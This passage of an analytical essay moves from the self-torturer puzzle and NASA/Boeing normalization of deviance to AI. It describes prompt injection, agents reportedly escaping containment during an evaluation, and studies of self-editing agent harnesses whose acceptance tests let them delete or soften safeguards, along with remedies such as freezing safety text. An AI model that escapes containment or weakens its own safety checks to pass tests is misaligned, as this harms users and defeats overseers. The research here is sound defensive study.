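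This explains how the company could know that a ten-day test is unacceptable without being able to say that cutting the test from 34 days to 33 is a mistake. Tests of 34 and 33 days may fall in the same category, or the boundary between categories may be too vague to separate them. For the same reason, Andreou's view gives the company a range of acceptable lengths but no reason to choose one length in that range over the next.

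It is less clear whether the first step is a mistake. Portmore criticises an earlier proposal of Andreou's, that an action serves someone's concerns well if it belongs to a course of action that does. He imagines a man, Imprudus, who will go all the way to 1,000 if he advances at all. Imprudus prefers 50 to 0 and could stop at 50 if he resolved to, but he won't resolve to. His first advance would belong to a terrible course of action, so on this proposal he ought not to make it. Yet he surely ought to advance to 50 with a resolution to stop there. He can't both refrain from advancing and advance to 50, and Portmore argues that nobody can have two obligations that can't both be met. Andreou could refuse to judge the first advance apart from what follows it. Portmore's complaint would then be that Imprudus gets no answer in the first week, when he must decide whether to advance.

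### Better, but not what he ought to do

Portmore grants that advancing would always satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but he denies that the self-torturer therefore always ought to advance. He holds that nobody can be obliged to do what they could do only by responding badly to their reasons. For example, even if it were true, and useful to believe, that a daily multivitamin lengthens life, Portmore says a person ought not to form that belief if she could reach it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

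Portmore then introduces Quintin, who has resolved to stop at 50 and has now reached it. Quintin would prefer 51. He might get there by accidentally knocking the dial, but he can't choose to have an accident. To get there deliberately, he would have to reopen his resolution because of the very temptation he made it to resist. Portmore considers this irrational, provided that the resolution was permissible and nothing relevant has changed. So Quintin ought to stay at 50, although 51 is better.

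Portmore concedes that if Quintin had a pill that would make him advance to 51, he should take it. The fault therefore lies only in how Quintin would get there. If someone offered him such a pill every week, he would face Quinn's puzzle again, unless he had also resolved to refuse the pills.

The argument applies only to someone who has made a resolution. White describes a self-torturer who makes no plan, trusts himself to stop before the pain gets too bad, and ends up at setting 1,000. He has broken no resolution, but he has clearly gone wrong. Portmore answers that he should have made one. Once going further risks taking him past every setting that he prefers to both 0 and 1,000, he must choose one of those settings and resolve to stop there. Someone who stops in time without a resolution has done nothing wrong.

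On this view, the self-torturer has an exact stopping place if he has already chosen one. Portmore takes no stand on whether that choice must be arbitrary. The self-torturer may also find it hard to tell when it is time to choose, since the last setting he prefers to 0 is vague.

### Comparing each step with everything before it

White argues that accounts faulting the self-torturer for abandoning a plan can't explain what is wrong with someone who never made one. In White's view, Tenenbaum and Raffman can explain this, but they give the self-torturer little guidance about any particular offer. White proposes that he choose as if he had planned sensibly from the start. He may move up a setting only if that move could have been part of a plan he could reasonably have adopted at 0.

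White borrows a rule from Carlson to decide which plans are reasonable. The self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. The test-period company would accept losing up to 24 days of testing, so it prefers 36 days to every longer test, including the original 60, but it prefers 60 days to 35. By Carlson's rule, it should stop at 36, so the approval that cut the test to 35 days was the mistake, even though the company preferred 35 days to 36.

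The rule also works for agents with less sharp preferences if they compare settings at wider intervals, using the narrowest spacing at which they can clearly tell that they have gone too far. If the company's managers can judge clearly only between settings at least ten days apart, they compare 60, 50, 40 and 30 days. They prefer 40 to both 50 and 60, but 60 to 30, so they should stop at 40. This answer to the puzzle comes closest to giving a number.

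Its weak point is that it makes the agent look back at options that are gone. The company can't return to 60 days, and economists usually advise ignoring what one can no longer change. White replies with the example of someone who has promised to buy milk on the way home, goes to the pub after work, and finds that the nearby shop has closed. If the shop had closed early, the inconvenience of going further would have excused her. But she caused the problem by going to the pub, and she has to answer for the whole evening, so she should walk to the late-night market. White says a self-torturer who moves from 399 to 400 is likewise completing a move from 0 to 400, and has to be able to defend that.

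Portmore doubts that this fits Quinn's puzzle, in which what someone ought to do depends only on how well the options satisfy his preferences. A self-torturer at 900 may not care at all whether his next advance would have fitted a sensible plan, and Portmore asks why such a plan should then bind him. The milk example doesn't settle the question, because the shopper owes the milk to someone else and the self-torturer has promised nobody anything. A company whose tests protect other people is closer to the shopper.

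White's rule has limits that matter more to a company than to the self-torturer. It binds only those who knew enough at the start to plan for the later choice, and it stops applying if relevant circumstances change in ways they could not reasonably have foreseen. Managers who wanted to cut testing again would have a motive to conclude that circumstances had changed. The rule may also give no guidance to someone who has already passed every reasonable stopping point. White leaves open that such a person might apply it afresh from a later start. But if the company had already cut testing to 30 days and applied the rule afresh from there, it would prefer ten days to every longer test still on the list, so the rule would let it cut to ten.

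## How organisations come to accept smaller safety margins

A company that has cut its test to 30 days and measures the next cut against 30 days is treating its latest compromise as the starting point. Organisations can do this for years without anyone proposing it. Engineers find an anomaly, a result that the design or the rules did not allow for. They study it and judge it tolerable. No disaster follows, so when the anomaly returns they compare it with the one they accepted last time, and a slightly worse case looks like a small departure from normal.

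In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces this process through the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. People may not object to the first decision to accept an anomaly, because it fits the organisation's usual aims and routines. If no obvious failure follows, the decision becomes a precedent. The people who made it grow committed to it, which makes it harder to reverse even when new evidence shows it was wrong. Newcomers who find the practice odd hear the reasons for it and learn to treat it as normal.

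### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

Any organisation doing hazardous work has to stay within three limits. If it earns too little, it goes out of business. If it asks too much of its staff and equipment, they can't keep up. If it takes too much risk, it has an accident. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described how managers look for ways to cut costs and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures push the work away from the first two limits and towards the third.

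Managers can see their costs in the accounts, and workers notice when they have too much to do, but the limit of safe operation is much harder to locate. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online introduction to the model, explains that accidents are so rare that operators have little evidence of where the limit lies. The limit can also move, for instance when an organisation adopts a new technology. In the test-period example, both managers and testers stood to gain from a shorter test.

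Some of this movement starts with the people who do the work. Written procedures never cover every situation, so workers improvise, and they keep the shortcuts that seem to do no harm. What they do slowly departs from what the rules say, which the organisational theorist Scott Snook called practical drift. He developed the idea from a 1994 case in which American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard.

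The safety researcher Sidney Dekker's account of drift gives more weight to time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises him as saying that an organisation under lasting competitive pressure moves towards the safety boundary through small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify. Drift differs from salami tactics in that nobody has to want the final state.

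These accounts explain why an organisation moves towards danger better than they explain why its own experts fail to see it. Vaughan addressed that question in her study of Challenger. She coined the term normalization of deviance for the way people come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal after repeating it without disaster. In her account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

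### The shuttle's O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The first ring held back the hot gas and the second was a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found that as tests and flights revealed damage, both organisations raised the amount they considered acceptable.

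In a 1977 pressure test, before the shuttle's first flight, a joint in its booster rockets opened slightly, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. By the end of 1982, NASA's managers agreed that the second sealing ring might not hold once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Many of them still believed that the second ring would usually work.

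The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Inspectors found eroded O-rings, or signs of heat or escaped gas around them, after 14 of those flights and nothing wrong after 9. The boosters from the remaining flight sank at sea. In the table, field joints connect the booster's segments, and the nozzle joint is at the booster's lower end.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
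|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on the first ring of a field joint | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Signs of heat in both nozzle joints | Did not mention it at the next flight's review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it |
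| 41-C and 41-D, April and August 1984 | Erosion on both flights | Began a study of the joints in spring 1984 and reported on it in August 1985 |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in four joints, and heat on a second ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-D and 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle erosion on both; on 51-B, a first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
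| 51-G, 51-F and 51-I, June to August 1985 | Erosion or signs of heat in nozzle joints on every flight | Concluded in August that it was safe to keep flying during work on a remedy |
| 61-A, 61-B and 61-C, October 1985 to January 1986 | Nozzle erosion on every flight, and field-joint damage on two | Listed the problem as closed, by mistake, five days before Challenger's launch |

Damage became more common over time, appearing on two of the first eight flights whose boosters NASA recovered and on twelve of the next fifteen.

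The design of the Space Shuttle's booster joints allowed for no erosion of the O-rings, but NASA came to accept some. After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA accepted the difference of 0.005 inches as a safety margin. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. But on flight 51-B, a ring lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and only the second ring held back the gas.

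Some of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, crews forced air into the joints to look for leaks, and the air blew holes in the protective putty. During flight, hot gas shot through the holes onto the rings. As NASA raised the pressure of the check on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA made each increase for safety, because the putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures.

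A few engineers warned of the danger in writing. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint could cost lives. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!"

### Who had to prove what

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted that the next morning would be colder than at any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would not seal the joints in time. On a conference call that evening, they advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, NASA's George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. When others on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

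Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his opposition, and Thiokol approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

Before an ordinary launch, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. Boisjoly testified that this time it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch would be unsafe. Lund described the same reversal and said he had recognised it only several days later. The joint was at about 31°F at launch, much colder than any flown before. The engineers could prove neither that it would hold nor that it would fail, so the reversal probably decided the outcome. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that proof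 of failure was impossible to find, since five of the joints did not fail even that morning.

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", which Feynman compared to Russian roulette. Such reasoning infers too much from a safe record, as the hidden-threshold calculation showed. Vaughan adds that the form of the evidence made this inference easy for NASA's engineers. Some signals of danger were mixed, because a flight with less damage or none often followed a bad one, as when two clean flights came after 41-D. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol partly blamed the damage on 51-C on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine, and frequent erosion looked like a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

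An organisation's structure can keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even when no one conceals it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but senior managers depended on the project engineers to tell them how bad it was. After 51-C, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings identified cold as a concern. Staff reduced it to a one-page chart for the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

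Vaughan's account of the Challenger accident is more convincing about the years before it than about the night before the launch. According to the Field Guide, an online guide to safety research, her 1996 book shows that the decision to launch came from conforming to norms and that no rules were broken. But Boisjoly and Lund both remembered that night's telephone conference as the opposite of normal practice.

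### Software that gained authority

A series of design changes gave Boeing's 737 MAX a dangerous system. According to Barkett and colleagues, when Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737. This was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots. The modified aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

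MCAS began as a minor system for rare moments when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded its authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Assessments found each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

This account has nothing like the shuttle's years of damaged rings. The danger lay largely in how the changes combined. Relying on one sensor matters little if the software can move the nose only slightly, but much more if it can overpower the pilots. An assessor who took the previous version as given could have approved each change without judging the combination.

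The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to check Boeing's work independently, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers when the engineers raised concerns.

### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind these disasters now operate together in the companies developing the most advanced AI. The first is production pressure. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test that could delay a release look like an obstacle. They think the burden of proof has already shifted, as it did at NASA, to those who want to slow down. Their support for this claim is rather thin, because the works they cite mostly analyse AI races in general, and none documents a release decision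 in the way that the Challenger testimony documents the launch decision.

Success can also give false assurance. When a model passes its tests and then causes no disaster, the company may take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. Barkett and colleagues consider this especially risky now, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation's live systems. OpenAI published a report on the incident in August, but a company might do that whether or not it was learning from its mistakes. Stronger evidence would be whether OpenAI held the next model to a stricter standard.

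AI companies may be prone to structural secrecy because their safety teams, product teams and leadership are separate, have different incentives and see different information. Several safety researchers have left AI companies and said publicly that their employers put products ahead of safety. Their accounts are first-hand, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

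Barkett and colleagues think weak independent oversight is perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing employees certified their own company's aircraft. Outsiders struggle to check the results because people gain the necessary expertise mainly by building AI systems.

Drift may be harder to see at AI companies than it was at NASA. NASA had a written design standard that allowed no O-ring erosion, so an investigator could later measure how far practice had moved from it. AI has few settled standards, and what the leading companies do tends to become the standard. However, Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

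A similar argument applies to individual products. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models don't follow instructions consistently. Attackers make the problem worse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may obey them. Companies still let models take consequential actions based on such material. Usually nothing goes wrong, and Rehberger says companies confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security and gradually become less careful or stop having people check the actions at all.

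That confusion is easy to fall into, because a month without incidents looks the same whether the defences are strong or nobody has tried to break them. Rehberger claims that companies in the industry are relaxing their checks, but the passage Willison quotes gives no count of them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence supports. They hypothesise that repeated satisfactory use widens the gap and that severe failures are too rare to close it, but they have not measured this.

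### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Anyone who studies only disasters will overestimate how dangerous drift is. Suppose 100 organisations run similar hazardous projects and half of them drift. Two of the drifting projects end in disaster, and none of the others do. An investigator who examines the two disasters finds drift in both, but the risk for an organisation that drifts is only 2 in 50, or 4%. If all 100 had drifted and the same two disasters had occurred, the investigator would have found the same thing, even though drift would not have helped to identify which projects were in danger.

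In a passage that *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, Dekker says that people may depart from procedure as often before a safe outcome as before an accident. Rasmussen held that people never follow rules to the letter. An investigator can therefore find broken rules behind almost any accident, including rules that people had broken harmlessly for years. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes further and says that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", through which they learn to handle uncertainty.

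Barkett and colleagues say they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. But the review gathered studies that had applied the concept, so it can't show how common the problem is among organisations in general.

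Hindsight is a separate problem, because investigators know which warning mattered. NASA's engineers had to pick out the O-rings from anomalies on many parts of the vehicle on every mission. Even the evidence about cold is less clear than it looks in the Commission's report. The Commission counted O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Those counts match the record for field joints alone. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. With the nozzle joints included, ten of the warmer flights had damage, and that chance rises to about 1 in 10. An engineer looking at all the joints could reasonably have been unsure.

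However, the field joints were the right ones to examine, and Thiokol's engineers had identified them as the greater danger before the accident. Their memos are the best answer to the charge of hindsight in this case. The charge is harder to answer for the shuttle Columbia, which foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged in 2003, because NASA had regarded foam damage as a maintenance matter since the first shuttle flight in 1981 and Vaughan found no comparable trail of memos from worried engineers.

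There is little good evidence about organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves, and Vaughan writes that researchers know less about them than about organisations whose drift ended in harm. NASA could stop when a threat was obvious, as it did when it halted flights to repair a cracked fuel duct on a main engine. It had far more trouble with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

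After Challenger, NASA made extensive reforms. It reviewed every item on its list of critical parts, began recording all anomalies and brought astronauts into management. Much of this did not last. Budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, and as safe flights accumulated, the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle returned. NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority over safety work that the Commission had called for. Columbia broke up 17 years after Challenger, but Vaughan cautions against concluding that the reforms failed, because nobody can know whether they prevented other accidents.

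### Telling drift from learning

Many relaxations of safety rules are justified. A new organisation may start with precautions that turn out to be useless, and keeping them forever would waste money and effort. But people whose safety standards are slipping can believe they are learning. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that NASA's engineers would work out what had gone wrong with the O-rings and fix it. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

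Barkett and colleagues suggest telling learning from drift by looking at what prompts an organisation to change its safety rules. The rules should change after new information about safety if the organisation is learning, but after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if it is drifting, in which case they should also become more permissive over time. They propose applying this test to successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks. The direction of change alone is weak evidence, and less informative than the timing, because good evidence can justify a looser rule and a company can tighten one for show.

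The O-ring record suggests that another test is whether the organisation gives up its reasoning when a prediction fails. The limit of 0.090 inches was a real prediction, and flight 51-B exceeded it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, explained that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a weak leak check had passed one that couldn't seal. NASA raised the pressure of the check and continued to fly. Mulloy had supporting test data, and his explanation may have been correct. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted the similar analysis for the field joint. NASA had placed no launch constraint on the field joints.

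A safe record is good evidence only if it comes from similar conditions. To justify flying the space shuttle with only one dependable O-ring in each booster joint, Thiokol cited the Titan III rocket, which had a single ring in each joint and an excellent record. But Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep much of the hot gas away from the ring, whereas only putty protected the shuttle's rings.

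In the test-period example, the managers could say before each cut which result would make them restore the lost day. The testers could then plant the kinds of faults that take longest to appear and see whether the shorter test caught them. If it did, the company would have evidence about the shorter test that fifty safe releases might not have provided. AI companies often receive new test results and news of a rival's model within the same few weeks, so an outsider who can see only the published rules would struggle to tell whether a looser rule that follows both is a sign of learning or of drift. For that, the outsider would need the minutes of the meeting that approved the rule.

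## How acceptance tests let AI agents lose their safeguards

Some AI systems now make long series of small changes to themselves. Researchers can run such a series many times under different rules, count how many runs end badly and measure what each change removed. Historians of accidents can study only the decisions that people made, and they mostly study those that ended badly.

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software and text around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes agents that improve their own harness while the model stays the same. The system runs tasks, looks for recurring failures, proposes an edit and tests the edited harness. If the edit passes, it goes into use and the process repeats. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, a model proposes small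 edits to its own harness, and a fixed rule keeps only those that improve performance without unacceptable setbacks elsewhere.

Such a loop applies stepwise acceptance automatically, and it is a myopic chooser because nothing in it predicts later edits. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) notes that an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, removed the logging that its detector of false statements relied on. Liu and Long ran 411 loops to find out when an acceptance test lets an agent lose its safeguards.

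### Four safeguards against one harm

In their main experiment, an agent does errands in simulated apps and keeps notes that include login details. Some tasks contain a trap, because the notes for the app hold another user's login. The agent does harm if it acts through that person's account, which a program detects from the record of its actions. Its instructions contain four safeguards:

- Owner labels name the person each login belongs to.
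- The login check tells the agent to use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own.
- The account check tells the agent to confirm, after logging in, that the account is the requester's.
- The general caution forbids acting on anyone else's account.

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, from all four to none, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. They call a combination protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. The margin of a protected combination is the smallest number of further deletions that raises harm above 5%. Combinations already above the limit have a margin of 0.

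| Safeguards kept | Harm in trap tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Owner labels and login check, with or without the others | 0% | 2 |
| Owner labels but no login check, with or without the others | 0% | 1 |
| Login check but no owner labels, with or without the others | 0.8% to 2.5% | 1 |
| Account check and general caution | 5.8% | 0 |
| General caution only | 16.7% | 0 |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 0 |
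| None | 69.2% | 0 |

Either the owner labels or the login check is enough by itself for this model. Deleting the login check from the full set therefore leaves harm at zero but halves the margin. So and colleagues call a deletion masked if harm is within the limit both before and after it, because the remaining safeguards hide the loss. (The account check looks weak partly because the detector counts the check itself as use of the other person's account. Without that quirk the full set has a margin of 3, and the main results stay the same.)

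One loop shows how masked deletions accumulate. Its test required a higher score on a batch of 40 tasks and no new harm in the batch's trap tasks, which numbered about four on average. The loop first deleted the account check, which left the margin at 2. It then deleted the owner labels, which reduced the margin to 1. Harm rose only from zero to 2.5% because the login check still blocked nearly all of it. If the risks are independent, four trap tasks have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.975^4) of revealing harm that occurs 2.5% of the time. The loop then deleted the general caution. The next five proposals were to delete the login check, and all of them failed the test, so the loop ended with one safeguard and harm still under the limit.

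Using the original instructions as a fixed baseline would not have helped much, because harm hardly increased. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% would take about 700 runs of each version.

### Safeguards deleted by luck

In 393 of the 411 loops, So and colleagues planted the edits themselves. They proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for up to eight rounds, and recorded whether each deletion passed. The results show how a test handles such deletions but can't show how often agents would propose them on their own.

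The simplest test accepts a new version if it solves at least one more of the 40 tasks than the old one. In the login experiment, 48% of the proposed deletions passed this test. Five of the six loops that used it ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards at all.

A significance test checks whether luck could easily explain the improvement. It counts only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that solves such a task. The new version would then solve all five of five such tasks with a probability of 1 in 32, or 3.1%, so an edit with that result passes at the usual 5% limit. An edit that wins four out of four fails, because the probability is 6.25%. Only 4% of the deletions passed this test, and none of the six loops that used it ended unprotected.

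Most of the apparent gains that passed the simple test were noise. An edit that changed nothing would have passed about 36% of the time, compared with 63% for masked deletions. On fresh tasks, the final versions from those loops solved 35.8%, slightly fewer than the 40% that the original solved. The self-torturer receives real money for each step, but these loops lost their safeguards in exchange for gains that mostly did not exist.

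The significance test protects the safeguards by rejecting nearly every edit. An edit that really improved success by 7.5 percentage points would pass only 8% of the time, compared with 96% under the simple test. Each round also gives a bad deletion another chance to pass. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, So and colleagues project that the chance of ending unprotected would be 19% after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

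### Safeguards deleted for a real gain

A significance test offers little protection when a safeguard really lowers the agent's success rate. In a simulated computing service studied by So and colleagues, an agent clears out old entries and does harm if it deletes one still in use. One safeguard tells it to ask the owner before deleting anything. When the agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. For three of the models tested, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough by itself. The significance test still accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove it from the full set.

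They then gave the agent enough steps and directly controlled how much the safeguards lowered its success rate, by having the owner fail to reply on some tasks. With 40-task batches and six loops at each level, no loops ended unprotected when the safeguards lowered success by 0 or 3 percentage points. One did at 8 points, all six did at 15 and four did at 32.

Larger batches made the deletion easier. Suppose the safeguard costs 15 points. In a batch of 20 tasks, the version without it solves about three more, fewer than the five it needs to pass. In a batch of 40 it solves about six more and will often pass. More generally, if a deletion raises success by g on average, and the difference between the two versions on a single task has standard deviation σ, the gain stands out from the noise in a batch of n tasks by

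z = g√n / σ.

The test usually accepts the deletion once z is above about 1.6, so with four times as many tasks it can confirm a gain half as large. Similarly, a company that tested its proposed cuts more thoroughly could become surer that each one saved money without learning anything about the safety margin.

| Tasks per batch | Predicted cost at which half the loops end unprotected | Loops that ended unprotected |
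|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 0 of 6 at a cost of 15 points |
| 40 | 9 points | 1 of 6 at 8 points, 6 of 6 at 15 points |
| 120 | 3 points | 5 of 6 at 3 points, 5 of 6 at 8 points |

So and colleagues committed to these predictions before running the loops at the new batch sizes. The 120-task batches are weaker evidence than the others because they repeated tasks from a pool of 60 ordinary ones. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten accepted deletions.

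The wider record of predictions by So and colleagues is mixed. Of their 177 registered predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. None of the other seven reversed a claim, but some effects were smaller or larger than predicted and some safety tests protected less well. They also settled on luck as the explanation for the login experiment only after an effect they had predicted there failed to appear. The batch-size result deserves more confidence because they correctly predicted where protection would break down.

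### Harm under a weaker model

An acceptance test can also measure harm directly, as the one in the worked example did. So and colleagues tried a much larger check of 120 trap runs for each new version. In a variant where each trap had exactly one safeguard that could stop it, this check rejected all 23 deletions that had passed the simple test, and every loop kept all its safeguards. In the login experiment, where safeguards overlapped, the check kept harm below the limit but let the margin fall to 1 in five of six loops.

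A lost safety margin does no damage until something else changes. In their experiment, So and colleagues changed the model, running the final instructions with the weaker Qwen3-30B.

| Acceptance test | Loops unprotected under the original model | Average final margin | Harm under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Higher score, no new harm in the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
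| Higher score, 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Higher score, harm within the limit when any one safeguard is removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

When the instructions from the worked example retained only the login check, the original model caused harm in 2.5% of trap runs and Qwen3-30B did so in 57.5%. Neither model caused harm in any trap run when the instructions included all four original safeguards.

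How often Qwen3-30B did harm depended on which safeguards remained. This suggests that it wasn't simply trying anything when it got stuck, even though it was a weak model that solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks. It did harm in 2 of 200 runs with the owner labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 without them. Owner labels and the login check were interchangeable for DeepSeek's model, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the labels. The loops had therefore deleted safeguards that were redundant for DeepSeek's model but essential for Qwen3-30B.

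This danger depends on someone reusing the instructions with a weaker model without testing them again. A company might do that to save money, but is unlikely to do so with a model that fails 95% of its tasks. When two stronger models used the final versions that were still protected under the original model, the gap between the significance test and the other tests was only 2.5 percentage points. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. When So and colleagues removed the rule about asking for confirmation in a customer-service test, DeepSeek's model still asked before all 136 changes it made.

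### Freezing safeguards or testing without them

So and colleagues found two remedies that preserved depth, the overlap between safeguards. The first was a form of binding in which they froze the safety text and let the loop edit only the rest. They tried it in four loops where a model wrote its own edits to make the instructions require fewer resources to follow. Agents using the edited instructions did no harm under the original model and did harm in 1.9% of runs under Qwen3-30B. They also solved more ordinary tasks than agents from any other group of loops where a model wrote its own edits.

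Freezing text to protect safeguards requires knowing which text to freeze. One of the four loops added a tip, outside the frozen part, that discouraged extra account checks. Something similar happened when So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times. GEPA's final versions kept every login rule unchanged, but in two of them it had rewritten the template for the agent's notes to include an instruction to log in with the stored details. Under Qwen3-30B, these two versions led to harm in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. Those are few events from only three GEPA runs, but they show that a rule can stay unchanged while text elsewhere undermines it.

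The second remedy was to remove each safeguard in turn from the proposed version and check that harm stayed within the limit each time. This tests for the overlap between safeguards that ordinary tests miss. A similar test would have required the engineers of the shuttle boosters to check whether each joint would hold if its first O-ring failed. With this test, none of the six login loops ended unprotected. But each check used only 30 runs, so a version with a true harm rate of 10% would pass such a check 18% of the time.

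Both remedies also worked in the computing service, where safeguards lowered the success rate. Freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered success by 5 percentage points compared with loops under the simple test. Removing each safeguard in turn also protected all six, but it kept three safeguards and lowered success by 35 points. Freezing the one rule required knowing in advance which rule mattered most.

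When models wrote their own edits, they rarely deleted a safeguard outright, as the planted edits had. More often they softened it, for example by making the account check conditional. Of ten accepted edits to safety text, seven relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, an accepted edit raised success by an average of 7.5 points over the version it replaced. Some softened rules, tested without the others, let through 19 points more harm than the originals. The removal test did not catch this reliably, and the login check grew weaker in all three loops that combined the test with free edits.

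### Other ways that agents lose safety

Other studies from 2026 found that self-improving agents can become less safe without deleting anything. Two additions that are harmless alone can be unsafe together, as changes to the 737 MAX were. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give an example in which one edit adds a person to an authorised group and another gives that group access to a bank account. They tested pairs of edits that were each safe alone and found 43 pairs that were unsafe together. The share of unsafe pairs ranged from 1.5% to 18% across three benchmarks, though the highest figure rests on two failures in 11 pairs. They also found 18 sets of three edits that were unsafe together even though every single edit and every pair was safe.

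An agent may also learn a useful habit in one setting and apply it where it does harm. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal assistants update themselves during ordinary tasks and then gave them safety tests. The updated agents failed 316 of 720 tests, while matching agents that could not update failed none. But Das and colleagues had searched for tests that showed this contrast, so neither figure is a typical rate. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the updated agents failed 32% and the agents that could not update failed 24%. That comparison is fairer, though the search influenced it too.

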